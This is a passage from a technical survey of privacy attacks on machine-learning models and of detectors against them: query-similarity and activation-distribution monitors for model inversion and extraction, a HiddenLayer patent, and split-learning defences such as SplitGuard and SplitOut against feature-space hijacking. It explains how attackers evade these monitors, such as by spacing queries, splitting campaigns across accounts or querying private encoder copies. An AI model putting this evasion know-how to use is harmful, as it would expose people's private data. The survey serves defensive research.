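False alarms are a bigger problem when attacks are rare. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) tests detectors of adversarial examples on streams in which 1% of the queries come from an attacker. In one test on handwritten digits, the Blacklight detector caught 60% of the attack queries and flagged 13% of the benign ones. In a stream of 10,000 queries, that means 60 correct alarms and 1,287 false ones, so about 4% of the alarms are real. This was by far the worst case in the study, and most false positive rates were below 0.5%. However, attackers may account for much less than 1% of a real service's traffic.

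### Attackers who know about the detector

PrivMon did less well when the attacker knew how it worked. An attacker targeting thousands of pictures at once could space out similar queries so that they rarely fell into the same window. Membership inference then succeeded 78% to 91% of the time, about as often as with no detector. A window 20 times as long reduced this to 50% to 65%.

Attackers could also check their own queries with AlexNet and avoid sending similar ones. For BREP-MI, this evaded every alarm but cut the attack's success to at most 16% of targets, compared with 70% and 90% without a detector. BREP-MI needs nearby faces to determine which way to move. A detector can therefore be useful even if it never raises an alarm, provided that the attack can't work without similar queries. Membership inference depended less on similar queries, and the best informed attacker still reached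 71% on one collection and 81% on another.

Newer model-inversion attacks may not need to send clusters of similar queries. Zhou and colleagues describe LOKT, a 2023 attack that also needs only labels. It has the model label synthetic images, trains substitute models on those labels, and then runs a white-box search on the substitutes. One set of queries can serve attacks on many people, so the queries don't have to cluster around a single face. PrivMon's evaluation doesn't include LOKT, but query similarity is probably a weaker sign of LOKT than of BREP-MI.

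Later stateful detectors are harder to evade. The method in *Query Provenance Analysis* links each query to a similar earlier one and evaluates the chain of queries as a whole. An attacker can make each step just large enough to pass a nearest-match test, but the chain still grows in an unusual way. Attackers who adjusted their steps in response to the detector had an average success rate of 4% against this method, compared with 78% against Blacklight and 88% against a similar detector called PIHA.

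These results are for adversarial examples. The method needs about 20 queries to raise an alarm, compared with about 5 for the other two. That delay would hardly matter against BREP-MI's 57,000 queries, but it could matter a great deal against vec2text, which recovers text from embeddings by repeated correction. One of the vec2text tests described earlier used only five corrections per text, and the method examines only chains of more than 15 queries, so such an attack would finish before the method started checking.

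### Does the method carry over to feature inversion?

PrivMon's results are for attacks on training data. Whether a similar detector would recognise feature inversion depends on what queries the attacker sends and who receives them. None of the work described here tests this directly, so what follows is inferred from how the attacks are designed.

Attackers often send queries to collect input-feature pairs for training an inverse network. The inputs don't need to resemble one another, and variety helps the network learn. FIA-Flow, which needs about 4,096 pairs, used ordinary photographs from ImageNet. If PrivMon flags 0.1% of the photographs that ordinary users send, it would flag about 4 of these 4,096, the same number as in any other 4,096 unrelated photographs. Its true and false positive rates would be equal, giving an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

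A detector could instead look at the traffic as a whole. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) tests whether the overall distribution of a batch of queries sent to a language model has shifted from that of recorded normal traffic. The batch can come from one account, a group of accounts or the whole service. Such a test might flag someone sending encyclopedia passages to an embedding service that normally receives customer complaints. It would be less likely to flag an attacker who sent customer complaints instead.

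*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) gives a limit on detection in this situation. If an ordinary group of users behaves exactly like the attacker's accounts in a share π of weeks, and the service accepts false alarms in at most a share α of weeks, no detector that relies on queries alone can catch more than α/π of the attacks. For example, if such a group appears one week in five and the service accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, a detector can catch at most 5% of attacks. In one of Khilar's experiments, which spread each attack over 50 accounts, only one detector kept false alarms to the intended level. It caught about 1% of attacks that used random prompts from real users, and 12% of attacks that used a narrow cluster of real prompts.

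Khilar studied attackers who want to copy a model. The campaigns that escaped every detector gave the copy at most 42% of the improvement that an easily detected campaign did, because ordinary prompts teach a specialised skill poorly. An attacker training an inverse network may not have to choose between avoiding detection and training well. The private inputs come from ordinary users, so queries that resemble ordinary traffic are also the best training data.

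Similarity detection is more likely to work against attacks that refine one reconstruction through repeated queries. ZSInvert embeds hundreds of thousands of texts to recover a single passage, and many of them differ by only a word or two. The black-box version of GINVER, an attack on split inference that Zhou and colleagues describe, estimates gradients by trying many inputs. Chen and colleagues explain that such estimates are accurate only if the inputs are close together, so the attacker can't easily make them look unrelated.

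However, the attacker can often hide these queries from the victim's monitor by sending them to a private copy of an open encoder or, in split inference, to the layers that run on their own phone.

| Attack | Queries the attacker sends | Similar to one another? | Can the attacker avoid the victim's monitor? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BREP-MI (model inversion) | Small changes around one face | Yes, especially at first | No |
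| LOKT (model inversion) | Synthetic images | Probably less so | Only for the final search |
| Training an inverse network | Varied images or texts | No | Often, with a private copy or their own device |
| GINVER, black-box | Many slightly different inputs | Probably | Often, with their own device |
| vec2text and ZSInvert, refinement | Successive versions of one text | Yes | Yes, if the encoder is open |
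| White-box searches | None | – | Yes |

The most promising use is therefore at a company that sells access to a closed text encoder. An attacker with stolen vectors from that encoder may have to send the refinement queries to the company. The company already computes an embedding of each query and could compare it with recent embeddings from the same account. PrivMon handles only images, and Ko and colleagues leave text to future work. ZSInvert would probably stand out because it sends so many queries, but a handful of vec2text corrections might not.

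Even then, the company would see only the refinement and wouldn't know whose vectors the attacker had stolen. An attack such as masked diffusion, which queries the encoder only to embed its training texts, would involve no refinement to detect.

### What later surveys report

Monitoring for similar or unusual queries has developed mostly as a defence against model extraction. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) finds that monitors such as PRADA and SEAT detect large numbers of structured queries well but may fail when an attacker imitates benign ones. This matches the evidence from privacy attacks, where BREP-MI's queries have an obvious structure but a varied collection of training pairs has very little.

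Surveys that cover inversion report less progress. In an updated version of their survey, Zhou and colleagues note that large query campaigns can show up as unusual traffic, but they consider it an open question whether a defender can flag inversion queries without harming legitimate users. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, list runtime detection of "inversion-like queries" as a type of defence, but the only work they cite for it is a 2024 paper on watermarking models to protect them from theft.

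## Can a model's activations show that it is being attacked?

PrivMon looks for queries that resemble one another, so it misses attackers whose queries are all different. Another kind of detector compares the whole set of a user's recent queries with normal use. A traffic-sign classifier normally receives traffic signs, so a user who sends it a thousand holiday photographs stands out even if no two are alike. These detectors usually compare activations, because an image's activations reflect its content better than its pixels do. The tests described below all concern model copying, not feature inversion.

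### The HiddenLayer patent

US patent 12,328,331 describes such a detector in detail. It belongs to HiddenLayer, an AI security company in Austin, Texas, which filed it in February 2025 and received it that June. Jia, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of privacy attacks on machine learning models*, want to catch people who use queries to extract private training data. Their detector works as follows:

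1. Before the model goes into service, run its training data through it and record the activations at one or more inner layers. These are the reference activations.
2. During service, record the activations that each user's queries produce. The model computes them anyway, so collecting them costs almost nothing.
3. At intervals, measure how far the user's activations as a whole are from the reference activations. This is the overall distance.
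4. Group the queries by the class that the model predicts, such as "cat" or "dog", and compare each group with the reference activations for the same class. This is the class distance.
5. Raise an alarm only if both distances are above their thresholds. The service can then block the user, alter the queries or withhold the answers.

The class distance is meant to protect honest users whose traffic is repetitive, such as video surveillance, because PrivMon would flag that traffic. A camera above a car park sends almost nothing but images of cars, so its overall distance is high. But its activations should resemble those of the cars in the training data, which keeps the class distance low.

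For a monitoring company without access to its client's training data, Jia and colleagues suggest starting from random activations, or from those of similar public data, and adjusting them until the model's remaining layers predict a chosen class with high confidence. They reason that models are usually most confident about their own training data. The method resembles model inversion but stops at an inner layer. The resulting activations may be a poor reference, because maximising confidence can make them more extreme than those of any real picture.

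The inventors claim that their method takes less computation than conventional methods and has a significantly lower false positive rate, even when honest queries are very similar. They mention empirical results, but the patent gives no detection rate, false positive rate, running time or test data. Patent offices don't test inventions against rival methods, so the fact that the patent was granted doesn't support these claims either.

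### The Fréchet distance

Both distances in the patent are Fréchet distances. The patent doesn't give a formula, but it cites Heusel and colleagues (2017), *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, who introduced a version that is now a standard test of image generators. It reduces each set of activations to a mean and a covariance matrix, then computes

‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr( S₁ + S₂ − 2 (S₁S₂)^(1/2) )

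Here m₁ and m₂ are the two means. S₁ and S₂ are the covariance matrices, which describe how much each activation varies and how each pair of activations varies together. Tr is the trace, the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The formula assumes that both sets of activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.

With only one activation, each covariance matrix is a single number, the variance σ². The trace becomes σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁σ₂, and the formula simplifies to

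(m₁ − m₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

Suppose a model tells cats from dogs and the detector watches one activation. In the training data, this activation averages 6 for cats and 14 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 3 in each class. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, the overall mean is 10 and the overall standard deviation is 5. Five users might then score as follows:

| What the user sends | Mean | Standard deviation | Overall distance | Class distance |
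| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Varied cats and dogs | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Many different dogs | 14 | 3 | 20 | 0 |
| Camera frames of one dog | 16 | 1 | 52 | 8 |
| Strange images that the model labels "dog" | 24 | 2 | 205 | 101 |
| Small variations on a typical dog | 14 | 1 | 32 | 4 |

With both thresholds at 15, only the strange images trigger an alarm. The camera passes, as intended, but so do the small variations on a typical dog, which could come from a model-inversion attack such as BREP-MI. No choice of thresholds would catch this attacker without also flagging the camera, because the camera scores higher on both distances. The detector therefore depends on attack images having unusual activations. Generated images may well have them, but the patent has no data on this.

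The formula also uses only the mean and the covariance. If half of a user's queries had an activation of 5 and the other half 15, the mean would be 10, the standard deviation 5 and the overall distance zero, although the two distributions are different. As Wu (2026) explains in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, the formula is exact for Gaussians and certain other distributions that share a shape, and gives a lower bound on the distance for the rest.

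In one sentence of the patent, Jia and colleagues describe a different quantity, calling the overall distance a "measure of similarity between curves" that takes account of the order of the points. Maurice Fréchet defined the distance between curves in his 1906 thesis, and Wu traces the distance between probability distributions to a paper Fréchet published in 1957. The curve distance is usually explained as the length of the shortest leash that lets a person and a dog finish walking along separate paths without turning back. If two users send the same pictures in opposite orders, the distance between their distributions is zero, but the distance between the curves usually isn't. The rest of the patent compares distributions, so the Gaussian formula is the sensible reading.

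### How many queries the distance needs

Collecting activations may add almost no overhead, but comparing them can take a lot of memory and computation. For a layer with 4,096 activations, the covariance matrix has 4,096², or 16.8 million, entries and takes up about 67 MB as 32-bit numbers. The class distance needs a reference matrix for every class, so a classifier with 1,000 classes would need about 67 GB, or roughly half that if the software exploits the matrices' symmetry. With the usual methods, the matrix calculations take about eight times as long when the number of activations doubles.

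The detector also needs many queries. A covariance matrix computed from n queries has a rank of at most n − 1, so it can record variation in at most n − 1 independent directions. Covering all 4,096 directions therefore takes at least 4,097 queries. With fewer, the matrix shows no variation in some directions, and the formula counts this as a difference between the user and the reference.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, worked out the size of this error when the reference distribution is known exactly. For d activations and n samples, the bias can be as large as a multiple of d²/n. Take 4,096 independent activations, each with a variance of 1, and a perfectly ordinary user whose true distance is zero. The formula would give roughly these values:

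| Queries from the user | Measured distance (true value 0) |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 8,200 |
| 100 | 7,000 |
| 4,096 | 1,200 |
| 40,960 | 100 |

A defender can allow for this bias by setting the threshold with ordinary users who have sent the same number of queries, since the bias will be about the same for all of them. That works for the overall distance but is harder for the class distance, because 100 queries might all be cats or might be spread over 50 classes with two in each. The queries in each class would need a threshold suited to their number, which the patent doesn't discuss.

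An analyst can remove most of the bias because it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. The analyst measures the distance once with a third of the samples and once with the other two thirds, then doubles the result from the larger set and subtracts the result from the smaller one. Chen and colleagues refined this method and, on generated images, needed only 10,000 samples to match the accuracy that an earlier version reached with 50,000. But FIA-Flow needs only about 4,096 queries, so an attacker could finish before the detector had a reliable measurement.

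A defender can instead use fewer activations or a different distance. *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (2022) notes that kernel distances, which average the similarities between pairs of samples, need fewer samples because they don't require a covariance matrix.

### Large language models and targeted records

Because large language models have so many activations per layer, Jia and colleagues propose monitoring a surrogate, a copy of the model fine-tuned with LoRA, and comparing its shorter lists of activations. This comparison takes less computation, but the service then has to run every query through a second model. LoRA only adds a small set of weights, so it doesn't by itself make that model smaller. An attack may also affect the surrogate differently from the original model.

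Prompts have no obvious classes, so the inventors classify each one by the function the model would call to answer it. A question about the weather in London, for example, is classed as a weather look-up. They suggest splitting prompts that contain several tasks, and classifying ambiguous ones by a vote among several models. This approach suits a customer-service chatbot with a fixed set of functions better than a general assistant, which answers many questions without calling any function.

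The patent also describes a way to estimate which training example an attacker is targeting. For each example, the detector finds the k training examples with the nearest activations and averages their distances. If a query's activation is within that distance of the example's, the detector flags the example as a possible target. Suppose an example has an activation of 10 and its three nearest neighbours are at 8, 11 and 14. The average distance is 2.3, so the detector would flag the example for a query at 11.5 but not for one at 13.

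An ordinary query that resembles the training data will often fall within the average distance of some example too, so a single flag is weak evidence of an attack. Jia and colleagues suggest an alert when an example collects more than a set number of flags. An owner could use these alerts to identify whose record is at risk, but only for records in the training data. Feature inversion targets a new input, which has no entry among the reference activations.

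### VarDetect

Three detectors built to stop model copying use the same general idea and have published test results. The oldest is VarDetect, from *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021). It uses a separate network, a variational autoencoder, to turn each image into 32 numbers, instead of using the protected model's activations. Training pushes the protected model's training images towards one region and noisy versions of them towards another, so the defender needs no examples of real attacks.

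VarDetect keeps each user's last 100 queries and compares them with the training data using the maximum mean discrepancy, a kernel distance. The distance is zero when images from different sets are, on average, as similar as images from the same set. VarDetect raises an alarm if the distance is above a threshold.

The researchers tested VarDetect on classifiers for clothing, house numbers and traffic signs. The attackers sent random noise, altered versions of genuine images, or unrelated photographs from ImageNet. At a threshold of 0.5, VarDetect flagged all three types of attacker on all three classifiers and did not flag the honest users, including those who sent related items from classes missing from the training data. At a threshold of 1.0, it missed the attackers who sent ImageNet photographs on two classifiers. The results show only whether each type of user triggered an alarm, so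 they don't provide true or false positive rates.

Blocking flagged users worked well against some attackers but not others. It cut the accuracy of copies trained on ImageNet photographs from 94% to 7% on traffic signs, but the accuracy of copies of the clothing classifier trained on altered genuine images fell only from 85% to 76%.

Attackers can also dilute their queries with normal ones. VarDetect caught most attackers when 15% of their queries were malicious, but missed them at 5% in a test on the clothing classifier. Pal and colleagues give the threshold for the 15% result as 0.25 in one place and 0.5 in another. The difference matters because at 0.25 VarDetect also flagged honest users who sent images of unfamiliar types of clothing or traffic signs.

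### FDINet

*FDINet* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the protected model's activations. For each class, the defender picks 20 or 100 training images, called anchors, that the model classifies with high confidence. FDINet compares each query with every anchor in the query's predicted class, measuring the distance between their activations at five layers. A small classifier uses these distances to label the query normal or suspicious. The final score is the share of suspicious queries in a batch of 50 or 500.

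Across six copying attacks and four image classifiers, FDINet detected 80% to 100% of attack batches and wrongly flagged up to 4.1% of legitimate ones when each batch contained 50 queries. With 500 queries per batch, it again detected 80% to 100% of attack batches, with no false alarms. The 500-query results are all whole percentages, which suggests that about 100 batches of each kind were tested. With no false alarms in 100 batches, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%.

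FDINet may detect attackers less often than reported when their data is unfamiliar to it. Its small classifier learns from examples of "abnormal" images. For three of the four tasks, Yao and colleagues took these examples from the same public collections as the images used in two of the attacks, though the individual images were different. A real defender wouldn't know which collection an attacker would use.

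Attackers who know about FDINet can alter their images to bring the activations closer to those of an anchor. In one attack on a classifier of everyday objects, this cut the detection rate from 80% to between 32% and 51%. Most of the other attacks remained easy to detect. Attackers who instead padded their batches with normal images needed 2.5 to 5.8 times as many queries in total.

### Account-aware distribution discrepancy

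The detector closest to the patent is account-aware distribution discrepancy, or ADD. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy*, store a mean and covariance matrix for each class of the training data. For each account, ADD keeps the features of the last N queries, groups them by predicted class, and computes

score = the sum over classes of (queries in the class / N) × (Fréchet distance for the class)

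If an account has sent 6 dogs with a class distance of 2 and 2 cats with a class distance of 10, its score is 6/8 × 2 + 2/8 × 10 = 4.

In the main tests, honest users sent images from the same collection as the training data, and attackers sent images from another. With eight queries, ADD separated the two perfectly for three of the five classifiers. The hardest classifier had 100 categories. ADD needed 256 queries for it and reached an AUC of 0.98, missing 11% of attack queries at a threshold that flagged 5% of honest ones. In a more realistic test, the honest users' images came from a different source and often covered only a few classes. With a window of 16 queries, ADD then missed between 1% and 14% of attack queries at the same 5% false positive rate, which is far too high for a busy service.

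Eight queries are enough, even though estimating a covariance matrix takes many more. With eight queries and ten classes, most groups contain one query or none. For a single query, the Fréchet distance is the squared distance from the class mean plus a constant for that class, so most of the information probably comes from the means.

Mei and colleagues also tried a single overall distance with no classes, which performed poorly when honest users sent only a few classes of image. This supports the patent's design, which doesn't rely on the overall distance alone. But the honest users in the test still sent varied pictures, so the result doesn't establish that near-identical video frames would pass.

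ADD delays each query by less than 5 milliseconds. For each account, it stores 64 features of 256 numbers each, which takes 64 KB. When ADD flags a query, the service returns a random label, and this reduced the accuracy of most copied models to little better than guessing. However, each new account starts with a window full of training images, so its first few queries are likely to pass. An attacker could exploit this by opening many accounts, a problem that Mei and colleagues leave unsolved.

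| | VarDetect | FDINet | ADD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it compares | Output of a separate autoencoder | Activations at five layers of the model | Features from the model's encoder |
| Queries per decision | 100 | 50 or 500 | 8 to 256 |
| Attacks caught | All three types at a threshold of 0.5 | 80–100% | 86–100% |
| False alarms | None at that threshold, but no rate given | Up to 4.1% with 50 queries, none with 500 | 5%, fixed for the comparison |

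These figures come from different attacks and datasets, so they don't establish which detector is best. They may also be too optimistic. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* points out that researchers usually test such detectors on accounts that send either only honest queries or a complete attack, whereas real traffic can mix the two.

Attacks are also harder to detect when they are split across accounts. When Khilar spread copying campaigns over many accounts, monitors that checked one account at a time caught almost none of them. Pooling the accounts caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms. But the pooled monitor detects a coordinated change of topic, so it cannot distinguish an attacker from a customer who tests a model from ten accounts.

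### Copying a model and collecting feature pairs

A model copier and an attacker who trains an inverse network both start by collecting a model's responses to many inputs, which may be whatever public images are easy to download. VarDetect flagged ImageNet photographs, the kind that FIA-Flow trains on, when attackers sent them to a traffic-sign classifier. A distribution detector on a specialised model might therefore catch an inversion attacker whom PrivMon would miss.

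Inversion attacks resemble model copying less when the attacker has suitable data. Mei and colleagues assume that a copier has few images like the training data, because someone with plenty of them wouldn't need to steal the model. An inversion attacker may have plenty, and has a reason to use them, since inputs like those of ordinary users make the best training pairs. All three detectors could therefore classify this attacker's queries as normal. For a general-purpose encoder, even ImageNet photographs may be normal traffic.

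The two attackers also need different outputs, since a copier can work with the labels that any classification service returns, but an inversion attacker needs features or embeddings. In split inference, the attacker can collect the features on their own phone, so a detector on the server may receive nothing to analyse. Even if the attacker does send the features, ADD's random labels wouldn't harm an inverse network, which doesn't use labels. As with similarity detection, a company that sells embeddings from a closed encoder is better placed to detect the attack.

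Like the 2019 stateful detector, the patent's detector keeps a store that an inversion attacker would want to steal. It saves the activations of live queries for analysis and, if the training data is available, the activations of the training examples.

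## Can a client detect a server that steers its features toward inversion?

In split inference, the device's layers stay fixed, so a curious server can only use the features they produce. In split learning, the server also returns gradients after each training batch, and the client uses them to adjust its own layers. A dishonest server can send gradients that make those layers easier to invert. A client can often detect this attack, because the server has to send abnormal gradients hundreds or thousands of times before the inversion works well. But newer attacks get similar results with honest gradients, so the client has nothing abnormal to detect.

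### Training across a split

Researchers first promoted split learning for data that organisations can't pool, such as medical records. A newer use is fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes companies that want to adapt a large language model to their own documents, but can't afford the hardware and don't want to give the documents to a cloud provider. The company can run the first few layers itself while the provider runs most of the rest. If a deployed service keeps learning from its users' data, each update gives a dishonest server another chance to steer the client's features toward inversion.

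In language-model training, the label (the correct answer) at each position is the next token, so a client that sends its labels to the server has sent the text. A careful client therefore keeps the last layers as well as the first and computes the error itself. This doesn't prevent the attack described next, because the server still supplies the gradients for the client's first layers.

These attacks are feature inversion, not model inversion, because the server recovers each training example from that example's own features.

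### The feature-space hijacking attack

Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020), in *Unleashing the Tiger*, introduced the feature-space hijacking attack. The server doesn't need to know the client's architecture, weights or task. It needs a public dataset of the same general kind as the private one, such as other photographs of faces. Call the client's layers f. During training, the server does the following:

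1. Train its own encoder e and decoder g on the public images, so that g(e(x)) is close to x.
2. Train a discriminator D to output a number near 1 for features from e and near 0 for features from the client.
3. Ignore the client's real task and return the gradient of log(1 − D(f(x))). This quantity falls as D mistakes the client's features for those of e.
4. Once D can no longer tell the two apart, run the client's features through g to get the private images.

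Suppose each input is a number between 0 and 10, and the client's only layer multiplies it by a weight w, which starts at 1. The server's encoder multiplies by 3 and its decoder divides by 3. At first the client's features range from 0 to 10 and the encoder's from 0 to 30, so the discriminator D learns to associate large features with the encoder. The gradients returned to the client then raise w, which makes its features larger. When w reaches 3, the ranges match, and the server can divide any feature by 3 to get the private input.

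The discriminator only compares sets of features, because the server doesn't know which input produced which feature. If the inputs were spread evenly from −10 to 10, w = −3 would fool D just as well, and every reconstruction would have the wrong sign. Matching the features therefore doesn't guarantee correct reconstructions, although the reconstructions in the experiments were mostly accurate.

Pasquini and colleagues got good reconstructions of images of handwritten digits and clothing within about 1,000 training steps. Characters from many alphabets took about 2,000 steps and celebrity faces about 3,000. Giving the client more layers slowed the attack but barely changed the final error. Using a different collection of faces as the public dataset also made little difference, and the attack reconstructed images of infants when the public dataset contained none. When they removed one digit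 from the public dataset, the attack could still reconstruct it, usually with only slightly more error.

### SplitGuard and random labels

A client can't reliably detect a dishonest server by checking whether the model is learning its task, because it depends on the server to measure this. Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2022) point out in *SplitGuard* that such a server can train a genuine model on the side with the client's features and use it to pass an accuracy test.

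The client could instead train a small classifier on its own features, but features that the server can invert must retain the picture's content, including what identifies its class. In a test on handwritten digits, such a classifier reached 92.1% accuracy on features from honest training and 91.5% on features from training with random labels, a difference too small to be a useful warning.

SplitGuard uses a weakness in the hijacking attack. The expression log(1 − D(f(x))) doesn't contain the label, so a hijacking server returns the same gradients whatever labels the client sends. An honest server's gradients change considerably when the labels are wrong. To check for this difference, the client assigns random labels to about one batch in ten and discards the resulting updates so they don't harm the model.

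The client collects the gradients from these fake batches in a set F. It divides the regular gradients at random into R₁ and R₂, and calls the two together R. It then computes

S = ( θ(F, R) · d(F, R) − θ(R₁, R₂) · d(R₁, R₂) ) / ( d(F, R) + d(R₁, R₂) )

where θ is the angle between the sums of the gradients in two sets, and d is the difference between their average lengths. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The logistic function 1 / (1 + e^(−7S)) then turns S into a score between 0 and 1.

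Suppose that the fake and regular gradients point 1.5 radians apart and differ in length by 4, while the two halves of the regular gradients are 0.5 radians apart and differ by 1. Then S is (1.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1) / (4 + 1) = 1.1, and the score is above 0.999. If the server ignores labels, the fake gradients are another random sample, so both comparisons might give 0.5 radians and a difference of 1. S is then zero, and the score is 0.5. The researchers used a threshold of 0.9.

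They tested several rules for raising an alarm, each on 100 hijacking runs and 100 honest ones per dataset. The fast rule checks the latest score once training has passed a fixed early point. The voting rule averages the scores in groups of five and raises an alarm if most of the averages are too low. Both rules caught every attack. The table gives detection time as the share of the first epoch (one pass through the training data) completed at detection.

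| Images | False alarms, fast | Detection time, fast | False alarms, voting | Detection time, voting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (digits) | 1% | 2% | 0% | 55% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 9% | 2% | 0% | 55% |
| CIFAR10 (10 classes of photograph) | 20% | 11% | 2% | 70% |
| CIFAR100 (100 classes) | 90% | 12% | 11% | 65% |

False alarms are more common on harder tasks because the model is still classifying poorly, so wrong labels change the gradients less even when the server is honest. Waiting longer reduces false alarms but gives the attacker more time. When the fast rule raised the alarm, the attacker's reconstructions were little more than noise. By the time the voting rule raised it, they showed more of the original images, though the CIFAR reconstructions still lacked the originals' distinguishing features. SplitGuard increased training time on CIFAR10 by about 22%.

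Researchers later showed that a server that knows about SplitGuard can get around it.

### Gradients Scrutinizer and class similarity

Gradients Scrutinizer, which Fu and colleagues presented in 2023, sends no fake batches, so the server has no test to recognise. In honest training for classification, two pictures tend to produce more similar gradients when they share a label than when they don't. A hijacking server doesn't use the labels, so this difference mostly disappears.

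The client measures the cosine similarity of gradients within each class and between classes. *SplitOut* (Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues, 2023) describes how the detector combines three measurements into a score: the gap between the two average similarities, how closely smooth curves fit the similarities over time, and how much the two sets of similarities overlap. For example, if similarities range from 0.5 to 0.9 within classes and from 0.1 to 0.6 between them, the ranges overlap by 0.1 out of a total span of 0.8, or 12.5%. Under hijacking, both sets might range from 0.2 to 0.8, an overlap of 100%.

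This detector also cannot start until the model has begun to separate the classes. In a test on CIFAR10, *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024) started it only at training step 450. The detector still stopped the hijacking attack early enough to leave the server with poor images. But the client must choose seven settings for its score, and Erdoğan and colleagues argue that this makes it fragile on unfamiliar tasks.

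### SplitOut and outlying gradients

SplitOut needs fewer settings and uses labels only for ordinary training. Before training with the server, the client trains the whole network by itself on a small sample, such as 1% of its data. To do this, it needs to know the architecture of the server's layers but not their weights. The client then compares the gradients from this honest training with those the server sends.

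The comparison uses the local outlier factor, or LOF, a standard method for finding points that lie in unusually empty surroundings. Let d(p, q) be the distance between gradients p and q, and let dₖ(q) be the distance from q to its own k-th nearest neighbour. For a new gradient p with k nearest honest gradients q,

reach(p, q) = the larger of d(p, q) and dₖ(q)

density(p) = 1 / ( the average of reach(p, q) over the k neighbours )

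LOF(p) = ( the average density of the k neighbours ) / density(p)

A value near 1 or below means that p lies in surroundings about as crowded as its neighbours' own. A value well above 1 marks an outlier. (The SplitOut paper prints dₖ(p) in the first formula, but the standard definition uses dₖ(q), as does scikit-learn, the software library that supplied the method.)

With k = 2, honest gradients of 0, 1 and 2 have densities of 0.67, 0.5 and 0.67. A new gradient of 1.5 has a density of 0.67 and an LOF of 0.9, so it passes. A new gradient of 8 has reach distances of 6 and 7 to its two neighbours, a density of 0.15 and an LOF of 3.8, so it is an outlier.

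Erdoğan and colleagues set k to one less than the number of honest gradients, so the comparison includes nearly all of them and is not very local, despite the method's name. Distances are often uninformative for points with as many dimensions as gradients have. The method still works here because honest gradients cluster tightly, while those from a hijacking server scatter widely around them.

The client classifies each gradient from the server and keeps the last ten results. If a majority are outliers, it stops training. Without this majority vote, a single mistake would end an honest run. Suppose LOF wrongly flags 1% of honest gradients, independently of one another. Over the 782 batches in an epoch of CIFAR10, at least one mistake is almost certain, but the chance that any ten consecutive gradients include six or more mistakes is less than one in a million. In the CIFAR10 tests with 1%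 of the data, the vote cut false alarms from 98% of honest runs to 2%.

The main tests ran the first epoch 100 times for each type of server. Besides ordinary hijacking, the attacks included one that plants a hidden trigger in the model (a backdoor), one that can evade SplitGuard, and one that averages hijacking gradients with honest ones. The last column gives the structural similarity (SSIM) between the private images and the hijacking server's reconstructions when no detector stops it.

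| Images | Unmixed attacks caught | Mixed-gradient attack caught | False alarms | SSIM without detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.85 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100% | 98% | 0% | 0.68 |
| CIFAR10 | 100% | 98% | 2% | 0.52 |
| CIFAR100 | 100% | 100% | 14% | 0.23 |

SplitOut caught the unmixed attacks after 1.1% to 1.3% of the epoch, or about 10 batches, which is the earliest point at which the client has enough results to vote. SplitGuard's voting rule has similar false alarm rates but needs more than 500 batches. The mixed-gradient attack went undetected for longer, up to about 50 batches on CIFAR100, but the hijacking attack needs around 1,000 steps even for handwritten digits. With SplitOut running, SSIM stayed low on all four datasets. The false alarm rate is highest on CIFAR100, where the attack is least effective.

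To collect the honest gradients, the client trains the whole model on 9 batches for the two simpler datasets and 7 for the CIFAR datasets. Using more data eventually removed the false alarms, but the rate didn't fall steadily. On CIFAR100 it was 14% with 1% of the data, 41% with 10%, 14% with 25% and zero with 50% or more. At 50%, the client has to train the whole model on about 390 batches instead of 7, though it still detects hijacking after about 11 batches. With all of the data, detection on CIFAR100 takes about 63 batches.

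The client can also use SplitOut with only a rough idea of the server's architecture. In one test, the client trained a network with about half as many weights as the real one. SplitOut still caught every hijacking run, with false alarms in 4% of honest runs on CIFAR10 and 6% on CIFAR100. However, the client had to use 75% of its data.

These tests are less reassuring for a system that has already been training for some time, because honest gradients change as a model improves and those collected at the start become a poor reference. Erdoğan and colleagues tested an attack that began in the second epoch. With first-epoch gradients from 10% of the data, SplitOut raised a false alarm in every honest run, but with 50% it caught every attack without false alarms. When the client instead collected new gradients in the second epoch, 1% of the data was enough to catch 96% of attacks with no false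 alarms. A service that trains continuously would have to keep refreshing its reference gradients.

SplitOut's hardware requirements are a larger obstacle for language models. The method assumes that the client can briefly train the whole network, which is reasonable for a hospital with a small image classifier. A company that splits a model with tens of billions of parameters usually does so because it can't load the whole model. The published tests of SplitGuard and SplitOut used only small image classifiers, so they give little evidence about how well either method works when fine-tuning language models.

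### Attacks with honest gradients

All three detectors look for abnormal gradients, but a server can reconstruct private data without sending any. The hijacking attack changes the client's layers until they match an encoder that the server can invert. A passive server can instead train its own copy of the client's layers to match the real ones. In the one-weight example, it would leave w alone and adjust its own multiplier until the two ranges of features matched.

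Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, call their version SDAR. The server can't query the client's layers, which also change after every batch. It trains a simulator f̂ on auxiliary images x′ with known labels y′, minimising

ℓ( s(f̂(x′)), y′ ) − λ log D( f̂(x′) )

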